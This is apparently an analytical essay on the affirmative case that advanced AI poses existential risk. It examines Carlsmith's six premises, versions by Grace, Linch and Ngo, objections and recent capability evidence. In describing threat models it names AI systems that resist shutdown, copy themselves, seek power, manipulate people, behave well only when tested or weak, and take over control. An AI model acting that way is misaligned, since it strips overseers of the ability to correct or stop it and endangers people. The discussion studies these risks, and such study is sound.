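# The affirmative case that advanced AI is a serious risk: its premises and what they depend on

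## Arguing for a risk and answering objections to it

The affirmative case for AI risk is the set of reasons for believing that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. It is narrower than the public debate, much of which is objections and replies. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics called the fear speculative, or a distraction from present harm, and defenders answered them. A reader of only those exchanges may learn why several objections fail and still not know why anyone expected a catastrophe.

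An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or by a permanent loss of control over its future. A pandemic that killed everyone would be one. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term in a similarly broad sense that includes a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. Some writers, including Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, use it mainly for extinction. Disempowerment means that nearly all of humanity loses the ability to decide its own future. This could happen without anyone dying, for example if AI systems ran the farms, the armies and the courts, and everyone ate well, but no vote or strike changed what the systems did.

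A superintelligence is an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A single system that outperformed the best physicists at physics and the best diplomats at negotiation would be a candidate, but a program that could only beat grandmasters at chess would not. Misalignment is a mismatch between the objectives an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended, and it can occur in systems that are not very intelligent. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by a stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Anyone arguing that AI is an existential risk has to explain why nobody would correct a similar mismatch in a far more capable system before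 it did far more damage than ruining one manufacturer.

### Supporting a claim and defending it

An argument about future technology is at best defeasible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines as rationally compelling but not deductively valid. The premises support the conclusion, but new information could overturn it even if every premise remains true. Philosophers call such information a defeater, and John Pollock divided defeaters into two kinds.

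Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, illustrates two kinds of defeater with an example about swans. Someone has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that some are not. His statement is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false. Next Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's warning is an undercutting defeater of the argument from Herbert's statement. It removes the statement's support for the claim that some swans are not white, but gives no reason to think that claim false, since even an incompetent ornithologist may be right by luck.

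Both kinds occur in the debate about AI. A critic might argue that humanity will survive AI because it has survived every earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. This is a rebutting defeater, because it gives some reason to expect no catastrophe without showing where the argument for a catastrophe goes wrong. An undercutting defeater would arise if the argument relied on an experiment in which an AI model sabotaged its own shutdown, and somebody then discovered that the experimenters' prompt had told the model to stay running at any cost. The model's behaviour would no longer show how such a system acts without that instruction, so the experiment would give no reason to think AI either dangerous or safe.

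Rebuttal is symmetrical, as Pollock notes. The comforting inference from past survival counts against the case for the risk, but a strong enough case also counts against the inference, so a defender can reply with more evidence for the risk. Undercutting is not symmetrical, so other evidence for the risk, however strong, does not fix a flaw in the experiment.

Pollock's example also shows that a successful defence restores the existing support for a belief without adding to it. Once Simon has discredited Herbert, it is reasonable again to believe that all swans are white, because of the white swans already seen. If nobody had ever seen a swan, Simon's warning would have left no reason to think swans are white.

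The same holds when beliefs come in degrees. Suppose that the affirmative case alone warrants 10% credence, or degree of belief, in a catastrophe, and that a certain objection, if sound, would cut this to 1%. Someone who thinks the objection 50% likely to be sound should then hold

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%.

If a defender now refutes the objection completely, credence returns to 10%. If *s* is the probability that the objection is sound, the credence is 10 − 9*s* per cent, which cannot exceed 10 because *s* cannot be negative. Anyone who holds 30% therefore needs a further reason, and even a credence of 10% needs support beyond the refutation.

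A long run of refutations can hide this. Take two such objections, independent of each other, each 50% likely to be sound and each sufficient to bring the figure down to 1%. There is only a 25% chance that both fail, so credence starts at 3.25%. Refute both and it triples. To a reader following along, the case may seem to gain strength with each reply, when it is only recovering what the objections had taken away. (One might argue that if able critics search hard and find nothing better, their failure is itself a sign that the case is sound. Perhaps so, but that is a new piece of positive evidence, and somebody has to argue for it.)

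### Three objections and what their refutation leaves open

Swoboda and colleagues provide a good example of defending the case for AI risk against objections. They noticed that sceptics of existential risk from AI made their case in interviews and opinion pieces but seldom in academic journals. So they wrote out three popular objections, each as numbered premises with a conclusion, and tested the premises.

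According to the Distraction Argument, talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm that AI does now. Such talk supposedly feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they press for self-regulation, helps companies steer the conversation towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that it has these effects. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they argue that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the concern about existential risk. They also cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. One governor's choices in one year are weak evidence about politics in general, and Swoboda and colleagues concede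 that there may be some trade-offs between addressing existential risk and addressing present harm.

Even if the reply succeeds entirely, it shows only that people can discuss existential risk without neglecting present harm. We remain just as uncertain whether there is such a risk, because the Distraction Argument doesn't address that question. Talk of a danger may or may not distract people, whether the danger is real or imaginary. The objection therefore neither rebuts nor undercuts the affirmative case, and even if it were sound, it would have left the figure in the worked example at 10%.

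The Argument from Human Frailty holds that AI threatens humanity only through human recklessness, ignorance or malice. It concludes that, because society already has good reason to curb those, it has little need to spend much on studying scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if "frailty" has its ordinary meaning, the first premise looks false, since researchers who work separately and blamelessly could produce results that are dangerous in combination. If the word also covers that case, then every technological harm results from frailty, and the premise is true but trivial. They add that nobody can tell which frailties matter most without studying the scenarios that the argument would set aside. This is a persuasive case for funding such research, but it assumes that a takeover is likely enough to be worth studying. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge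 that the Argument from Human Frailty does not address whether superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Only the third objection, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, bears directly on the probability. Its proponents grant that a superintelligence may have goals that conflict with human values, but argue that people will have several chances to stop it. People can decline to build it, as the psychologist Steven Pinker advises ("don't build one"). They can also keep control of the power and chips it needs, refuse it access to weapons, and switch it off. If this argument is right, it rebuts the step in the affirmative case from a dangerous system to a loss of control.

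Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before a superintelligence exists and those after. Before it exists, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to, but no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues argue that once a superintelligence exists, it could earn money on financial markets, hack into military networks, manipulate people and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to switch it off.

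The second half of this reply is evidence only of how companies treated one request at one time. The first half depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence that Swoboda and colleagues take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. Those domains include hacking, persuasion and planning, so it is hardly surprising that an off switch would be unreliable against a hostile system of this kind. The reply does not show that anyone will build such a system, that its goals would be hostile, or that a system with more modest advantages could also evade shutdown.

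The most striking gap in the paper by Swoboda and colleagues concerns goals. In their introduction they quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She was objecting to a central part of the affirmative case, but none of the three arguments they reconstruct includes her objection. They summarise the positive reasoning about goals and power in about a page, but as background to the objections. Their suitably modest conclusion is that the three arguments give no compelling reason to dismiss or deprioritise the risk, and the paper does not demonstrate the risk itself.

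### Analogies in place of arguments

Critics can fall short in the same way. One comparison that circulated on social media implied that AI will be harmless because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be harmless. This shows only that at least one fear was misplaced, which nobody doubted. A single case, picked because it suits the conclusion, isn't enough for a rebutting defeater. The critic would need something like a rate, showing how often warnings of this kind come to nothing compared with how often people ignored a real danger, as they did with tobacco and with lead in petrol.

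Believers in the risk, for their part, point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from the atom less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. They suggest that people who call superintelligence impossible may be mistaken as well. The example is a good reason to avoid total certainty, but it gives no reason to put the probability of superintelligence at 5% rather than 50%.

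Some sceptics ask for a positive argument that AI is a serious risk. In the LessWrong post *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Zoellner puts the probability of doom at 2–20% and sorts the arguments for a higher figure into bad ones and weak ones. The bad arguments are long lists of claims, most of them without evidence. The weak ones amount to the claim that AI will be powerful, that powerful things are unpredictable, and that AI could therefore doom everyone. Zoellner asks readers who disagree for an argument that is neither bad nor weak. For all the weak arguments together, Zoellner allows one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds, and reckons that this would raise a forecast of 13% to 30%, though doubling the odds gives 23%.

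Zoellner asks for support and relies on neither the Distraction Argument nor the coffee comparison, so refuting them would not answer the request. The condition that a good argument should fit into a sentence or two seems too strict. As a commenter replied, a chain of reasoning gets weaker with each added premise that must be true and with the doubt attached to each, however many words it takes to state them. The best-known version of the affirmative case has six premises. Zoellner's other condition, that each claim be self-evident or backed by evidence, is reasonable.

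### Where the positive reasons came from

The reasons accumulated over about seventy years. Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, but he said little about how this would happen. Wiener explained how a machine could do harm by pursuing exactly the purpose it was given. He warned that if the rules of victory in a war game differ from what a country actually wants, a machine trained on the game may sacrifice the country's survival to win on points, and may act too fast for anyone to understand and intervene. I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper of 1965, added a reason to expect very large differences in ability. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a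 machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines, in what he called an intelligence explosion. But Good also wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a system with a harmless goal can still be dangerous. Without special precautions, even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, since each of these would help it to play chess. In 2012 Bostrom generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, so an intelligent machine will not necessarily have benevolent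 goals. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined both theses with Good's intelligence explosion into one extended argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), returned to Wiener's problem. He used the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that he could not eat, to show how hard it is to specify what one really wants.

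## The core argument and its main versions

Bostrom and Russell each spread their premises across a whole book, which makes it hard to disagree with them precisely. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) made this easier in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by writing the argument out as six premises. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, presented it as the core argument for concern about misaligned AI. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) discuss a version of it, the "Problem of Power-Seeking", as one of the two influential arguments covered in *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of arguments for catastrophic risk.

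### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

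AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, has only some of these properties. Carlsmith counts it as an agentic planner, but its model of the world covers only the board, so it cannot take into account what would happen if somebody switched it off. A strategically aware system could predict this about as well as a person could, and would use the prediction in its plans. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not make a language model a planner, because the model isn't using the plan to choose its own actions.

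The argument is that, by 2070:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Given 1, there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Given 1 and 2, it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input they would meet in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Given 1 to 3, some APS systems in use will meet inputs on which, because of problems with their objectives, they seek power in unintended ways and with a high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
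5. Given 1 to 4, some of this power-seeking will grow, taken together, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Given 1 to 5, this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

The word "given" matters, because each premise after the first is a claim about a world in which all the earlier ones are true. The probability of the whole scenario is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

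P(1 to 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5).

Premise 5 concerns only a world in which APS systems exist and have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, so someone who is sure that nobody will ever build such a system can still consistently think the premise likely. The damage would be a sign that safeguards had failed, but it might also frighten governments into acting. Anyone who estimates premise 5 has to take both effects into account, rather than base the estimate on the world as it is now.

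Carlsmith put the product at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later. It covers only scenarios in which all six premises hold, but power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if premise 3 were false. For example, if safe systems were only slightly harder to build than unsafe ones, a careless company might still deploy an unsafe one.

Wiener's bottle factory raised the question of why nobody would stop a harmful machine in time. Carlsmith answers that some machines would try to prevent people from stopping them. If a system with faulty objectives does not seek power, it can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it will not resist when people step in. Carlsmith compares such failures to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable system that seeks power would be trying to spread, and it might be more intelligent than the people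 containing it. Premises 3 to 5 therefore concern power-seeking rather than every kind of misalignment.

Carlsmith's list omits several ideas that people associate with the fear of AI. He does not treat a very rapid jump in capabilities as essential, and he puts less emphasis than earlier writers on recursive self-improvement (the process behind Good's intelligence explosion) and on a single actor coming to dominate the world. He tries not to assume that an AI system maximises a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The system's objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant. The argument does not depend on the date 2070 either, which Carlsmith chose because he and many of his readers can expect to live long enough to find out whether he was right.

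Leaving these out makes the early premises easier to accept but leaves more for the later ones to establish. Carlsmith deliberately defines advanced capability as something short of superintelligence, and he concedes that his definition includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in aggregate. This makes premise 5 harder to support. If the systems surpass people at hacking and persuasion but not at much else, a defender of the argument has to explain how they could disempower everyone. A sudden leap to superintelligence would be one explanation, but this version of the argument doesn't assume it.

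*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) includes a version of the argument less than half as long. In its conclusion, Carlsmith says he thinks it more likely than not that powerful AI agents will become feasible within his lifetime. He calls it only "plausible" that unintended power-seeking will be hard to prevent, that people will deploy the systems anyway, and that attempts to correct the problem will fail. The argument does not need stronger claims than these. If "plausible" meant a 40% chance for each of these three steps, conditional on the ones before, the chance of all three would be about 6%.

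### Shorter versions and what they leave out

In *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (February 2026), the blogger Linch tries to make an argument that is as simple as possible. Linch argues that the largest technology companies are building systems that will surpass people at almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks, that many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world, and that nobody can specify what they will want or verify what they will do. Linch concludes that this can all end very badly.

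Linch supports the first step with the companies' stated aims, their spending and the speed of recent progress. The argument for the second is mainly about incentives. A factory owner, for example, would rather buy a system that runs the factory than one that only gives superhuman advice. For the third, Linch explains that developers train a model on huge amounts of text and then condition it to behave as a helpful assistant. Developers can correct open misbehaviour in familiar situations, but a system may recognise when it is being tested, or face situations unlike any in its training. In the last step, AI systems might kill people to stop them from building rival systems, or as a side effect of another project, such as cooling the planet to make data centres run more efficiently.

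According to Linch, none of this requires the systems to be evil, conscious or "truly thinking". They only have to be very capable, want something slightly different from what people want, and act on it. This clears away some irrelevant disputes, but it leaves open how different the aims must be and how likely a bad outcome is. People's values also differ from one another's, usually without fatal results, and most large undertakings can end badly. Linch also makes a stronger claim, that people who share the world with far more capable beings with different aims will by default not get what they want. But not getting what one wants could mean anything from a minor annoyance to extinction.

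Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlined the argument for a different purpose, as a target for her own objections. She drew on countless conversations with people worried about AI, and her outline has three steps:

- If people build superhuman AI systems, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, any given one is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are economically valuable, training may produce them by accident, and a system with inconsistent preferences may have reason to make itself more consistent.
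- If such systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Good goals are hard to find and hard to instil, while some disastrous ones, such as maximising a company's revenue, are useful for a time.
- If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will either destroy humanity quickly or gradually gain control of its future.

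Grace suspects that "goal-directed" changes meaning between the first two steps. A system that tries to make Walmart profitable the way a competent manager would is goal-directed enough to sell, and commercial demand gives no reason to expect more than that. But the second step needs a system that would take almost any effective opportunity to raise Walmart's profits, however strange. If the first step uses the weaker meaning and the second uses the stronger one, the second step doesn't apply to the systems the first step predicts. Carlsmith defines agentic planning once and keeps to that definition, but he still has to show that planners in this fairly ordinary sense would seek power.

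Grace also tries replacing "AI system" with "corporation" throughout the outline. Corporations pursue goals, those goals are not humanity's, and they can do far more than any individual. The outline then seems to show that corporations will take the future away from humans, which few people believe. The natural reply is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or resign. Carlsmith similarly points out that human abilities constrain corporations and human values guide them in ways that would not apply to a corporation without humans. The argument therefore needs a premise about which constraints work on corporations but would fail on AI systems, and Grace says the outline has none. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

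| Stage | Carlsmith | Linch | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable systems become feasible | Premise 1 | Step 1, with a higher bar for capability | Unstated; the outline begins with "if" |
| People build systems that pursue goals | Premise 2 | Step 2 | First step |
| It is hard to make their goals safe | Premise 3 | Step 3 | Second step |
| People deploy unsafe systems, which then seek power | Premise 4 | Deployment unstated; power-seeking only in the discussion of step 4 | Deployment unstated; power-seeking only as a reason for the second step |
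| People fail to stop them | Premise 5 | Unstated; step 4 asserts only that things can end badly | Third step |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | Premise 6 | Unstated as a step; extinction is the main example | Built into how bad the goals are |

Neither short version explains why anyone would deploy a dangerous system. A company that knew a system would act against it would have a strong reason not to deploy it. Carlsmith addresses this in premise 3, where unsafe systems look attractive to deploy anyway. Linch comes close to addressing it by observing that developers correct the misbehaviour they can see, which could leave hidden misbehaviour in place.

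These gaps affect how well each version withstands familiar objections. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous system, challenges Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5. But it can look decisive against Linch's four steps, because none of them explains why people would miss those chances. Mitchell's remark that a superintelligent system would not fail to care about human values challenges the claim about goals, which all three versions contain.

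Premise 6 is easy to overlook because the short versions of the argument end in extinction or an empty universe. Carlsmith needs it because disempowerment could leave everyone alive. He is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose after people lose control of them, and does not assume that humans should always keep power.

### The second-species argument

Another version of the argument compares humans with other apes. Humans are not stronger than gorillas, but the survival of gorillas now depends largely on what humans do. Russell calls the risk that humanity could end up in the gorillas' position the "gorilla problem", and Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls the argument the "second species" argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) Ngo argues that humans control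 the world more than any other species does because intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI systems become better at this and do not want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. In a later essay, Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise and the conclusion "That's scary." The premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans.

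Written out as an argument from analogy, it runs:

1. The fate of gorillas and chimpanzees is in human hands, and not the other way round.
2. This is because humans are more intelligent.
3. Some future AI systems will be much more intelligent than humans.
4. So, unless the two cases differ in some relevant way, the fate of humans will be in the hands of those systems.

To support the third line, Carlsmith points to the physical limits of the brain. Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, whereas a modern chip runs about two billion cycles in that time. The skull also limits the brain's size, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These differences are a good reason to doubt that human intelligence is anywhere near a ceiling, though they don't show that faster hardware thinks better.

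The second line is less secure, as Carlsmith points out. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence is not enough for control. Perhaps a species must pass some threshold that humans passed and chimpanzees did not, but what lies beyond it seems to include a great deal of accumulated culture and technology. Carlsmith notes that a lone, uneducated human would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. This is only partly reassuring, because AI systems can also form groups and use technology, including technology that people have already built. The danger therefore depends on what the systems can do together and what they have access to, and cannot be settled by comparing individual intelligence.

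Carlsmith gives more weight to a difference in origins. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, so they had no chance to make humans care about chimpanzees. People, by contrast, choose an AI system's training data, the behaviour they reward and the powers they hand over. This gives them far more influence than the chimpanzees had, though not control over the result. The analogy cannot show whether that influence will be enough, which is the question in premise 3.

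AI may also differ from humans in motivation, because a machine may lack the drives to survive and spread that any surviving species has. Comparing AI with humans therefore risks assuming these drives without argument. Ngo expanded the analogy into four premises: people will build superintelligent systems, these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, the goals will be misaligned, and the systems will gain control of humanity's future. He seems aware of the problem with motivation. Taking each premise as conditional on the earlier ones, he is least confident in the second, and he worries that his arguments about AI goals relied too much on anthropomorphism.

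The analogy still gives a reason for caution. Humans have used intelligence, cooperation and technology to change the planet more than any other animal has, so it is reasonable to expect that agents with still greater abilities would also change it a great deal. The assumption that people would remain in control therefore needs further argument. But the analogy gives no reason to think that these agents would be hostile, and no way to judge whether the chance of losing control is 1% or 50%.

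### Whether the reasons have shifted

By 2019 some people sympathetic to work on AI risk had noticed that the arguments for it were changing. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski found that the conclusion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* depended on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The jump explained how one system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and why people could not solve the problem by trial and error. It also made room for a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong. Later writers dropped the assumption of a sudden jump. Grace and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that misaligned systems could cause human values to gradually lose prominence, while others turned to dangers that do not require misalignment, such as misuse and war. Adamczewski, who credited many of his ideas to the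 researcher Ben Garfinkel, noted that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's.

Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, counted six distinct arguments, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest. He treated the number as weak evidence against their quality, because people who keep a conclusion but change their reasons for it may be arguing towards something they already wanted to believe. He also offered a reply, which he credits to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, a person could have feared deliberate use, an accident, a larger chain reaction than expected, or political instability. Campaigners with such different reasons might have seemed confused, but their overall concern would have been valid.

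How suspicious the shift is depends on why it happened. A commenter on Ngo's post suggested three explanations: newcomers had rejected the old arguments and devised new ones, the original proponents had changed their minds, or readers had misunderstood what the proponents were emphasising. The commenter thought the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. That seems right, but they would mainly be reasons to put less trust in the judgement of people who are worried. In Pollock's terms, this partly undercuts an argument from their authority. It gives no reason to reject a premise that readers can examine for themselves.

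Carlsmith grants that the argument has drifted somewhat, but says that for him and various people he knows it has stayed basically the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were problematic they might have incentives to disempower humans. He does not regard a sudden takeoff as essential. This is a fair reply to the charge that the whole argument has changed, but his summary is so general that changes would be hard to notice. In Bostrom's version, a sudden jump in capability explained why people would fail to correct a misaligned system. If progress is gradual, they may see the fault while the system is still weak. One commenter on Adamczewski's post answered that such a fault might be hard to fix even after people noticed it, and that they might keep using the system because it was "aligned enough" for the moment. That may be true, but it is a different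 reason from Bostrom's and needs its own evidence.

The structure has changed less than the support for it. Carlsmith, Linch, Grace and Ngo set different bars for capability and divide the argument in different places, but all of them rely on some form of the same four claims:

1. People build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Those goals diverge from what people want.
3. The systems seek power in pursuit of their goals.
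4. People fail to keep control.

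## The premise that capable, goal-pursuing systems will be built

The claim that people will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals depends on whether such systems are possible and whether people will choose to build them. The first doesn't guarantee the second. Cloning a human being is probably possible, for example, but a strong taboo has discouraged scientists from trying. Similarly, someone might accept that an AI system could outperform the best scientists and strategists, but doubt that anyone will build one or set it to pursue goals.

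The affirmative case requires only that people at some point, by some method, build and use AI systems that are together good enough at tasks such as research, hacking and persuasion to threaten human control. At least some of these systems must also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world that includes people and what they might do. No single system has to surpass humans at everything, and none of this has to happen soon.

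### Whether such systems are possible

Bales and colleagues draw on the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence, nothing in principle prevents people from producing it artificially. The argument does not show that engineers can find a design they can afford, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a whole planet to work with. It also does not show that AI could exceed human intelligence.

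Carlsmith argues that AI could exceed human ability because the brain has physical limits. It has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts. Its neurons are slow, and its signals travel at no more than a few hundred metres per second, about a million times slower than optical signals between computers. People also tire after hours and decline after decades. AI systems have the added advantage that engineers can copy and edit them. Machines have already passed people in arithmetic and board games, which is another reason to doubt that human ability is near a ceiling.

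Another doubt is whether "more intelligent than humans" means anything. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe the worry that learning, reasoning and creativity may not add up to a single quantity that a machine could have more of. They mention Bostrom's reply that a mind with ordinary human thoughts running a trillion times faster would surely count as more intelligent. The premise can also avoid the problem because it is about how well a system performs tasks. A system that beats the best people at hacking and military planning is worth worrying about even if no common scale ranks its intelligence against theirs.

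### What recent progress adds

Recent progress is evidence of what engineers can build. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a system's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 hours, but METR regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure cannot show how fast the horizon has grown since.

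The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra. Growth sped up in 2024 and has stayed at roughly 15 points a year, so progress is fast but does not appear to be accelerating further. Scores on single benchmarks can change more abruptly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, and the best AI system scored 0.5%. Six months later, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on its standard set-up.

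Gains in finished work have been smaller. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. These findings are good reasons to discount benchmark scores as evidence of how well AI can do science and strategy, the kinds of work that matter most to the premise. They are weaker evidence of a lasting limit, because they describe particular systems at particular times.

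Those who expect such a limit predict what Cappelen and colleagues call a technical plateau, in which the science proves too hard. On this view, making language models larger will never enable them to plan, or developers will run out of human writing to train them on and find that models learn badly from text that other models wrote. Cappelen and colleagues, whose paper looks thousands of years ahead, reply that these problems may matter for decades but hardly for millennia. That is enough for the modest premise, but it doesn't settle whether such systems will be built this century. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also mentions doubts about whether systems able to disempower humanity are feasible by 2070. Those doubts count against Carlsmith's dated version of the premise more than against the undated one.

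Linch argues in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* that all but the most bullish forecasters badly underestimated progress. For example, the median AI researcher surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python functions until 2027. Bales and colleagues conclude more cautiously that progress in AI may be especially hard to foresee, which is a reason to doubt predictions of both fast and slow progress.

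### What the premise can do without

A superintelligence would satisfy the premise, but so might a large number of systems with roughly human ability, which Bales and colleagues call supernumerosity. Training a second surgeon takes as long as training the first, but once an AI system can do a job, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of human-level systems that control much of the economy and weaponry and compete strategically with humans. Those systems could be dangerous even if none were smarter than a capable person.

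A large number of AI systems is not enough by itself to create the danger. Bales and colleagues make the danger depend on the systems cooperating, and a million copies that serve a million rival customers may not cooperate. The danger also depends on what the systems control, because systems that answer complaints have fewer opportunities to cause harm than systems that run a power grid. But Bales and colleagues point out that humans might voluntarily give up power to AI because it does useful work, as when an army hands over control of its drones.

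Good's intelligence explosion is also optional. In Chalmers's version, human-level AI leads to AI that surpasses most humans, which leads in turn to AI far beyond them. The final step relies on a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If *I* is the intelligence available and *C* the capacity to design, then

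*C* = *a* × *I*

for some positive constant *a*.

Small changes to this assumption make a large difference. If each generation of systems designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability grows more than tenfold after 25 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, capability levels off about 21% above where it began. Bales and colleagues ask why we should think proportionality more likely than diminishing returns. They also question whether intelligence can be measured in the way the equation requires, since it may make sense to call one system more intelligent than another but not 1.1 times as intelligent. In the thesis's favour, they note that it need only hold until systems are far beyond the human level.

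An intelligence explosion would produce the sudden jump that Bostrom's version of the argument relied on. Without one, gradual progress could still lead to systems capable enough for the premise.

The risk would be more urgent if such systems were near, because researchers and governments would have less time to prepare. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected it around 2050. Linch leaves open whether generally superhuman AI is 3 or 30 years away. Carlsmith adds that the date affects how much researchers can learn about dangerous systems from present ones, and a system built in 2050 may have little in common with those of 2026.

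The premise also doesn't require that these systems be built from language models. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) sets aside when superintelligence might arrive and whether language models can reach it, because neither changes the basic concern if people eventually build it. He is discussing superintelligence, but the same holds for less capable systems. If the systems are built from language models, they will probably know a great deal about people and institutions. Carlsmith observes that training on huge amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. Systems with a very different design might start out knowing less, but much of the evidence from today's models, whether reassuring or alarming, would not apply to them.

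### What it takes to pursue a goal

Carlsmith describes agentic planning as a system using its model of how actions lead to outcomes to choose actions whose outcomes rate highly by certain criteria, which are its objectives. Any internal mechanism counts if it is close enough to this to justify the same predictions. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it.

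A thermostat fails the test because it doesn't represent what will happen next or look for ways to reach its set temperature. It switches on the heating when the room gets too cold, but if someone opens a window, it won't try to get the window shut. A chess engine such as AlphaZero passes because it chooses each move by working through possible moves and replies, though like AlphaGo it has no strategic awareness.

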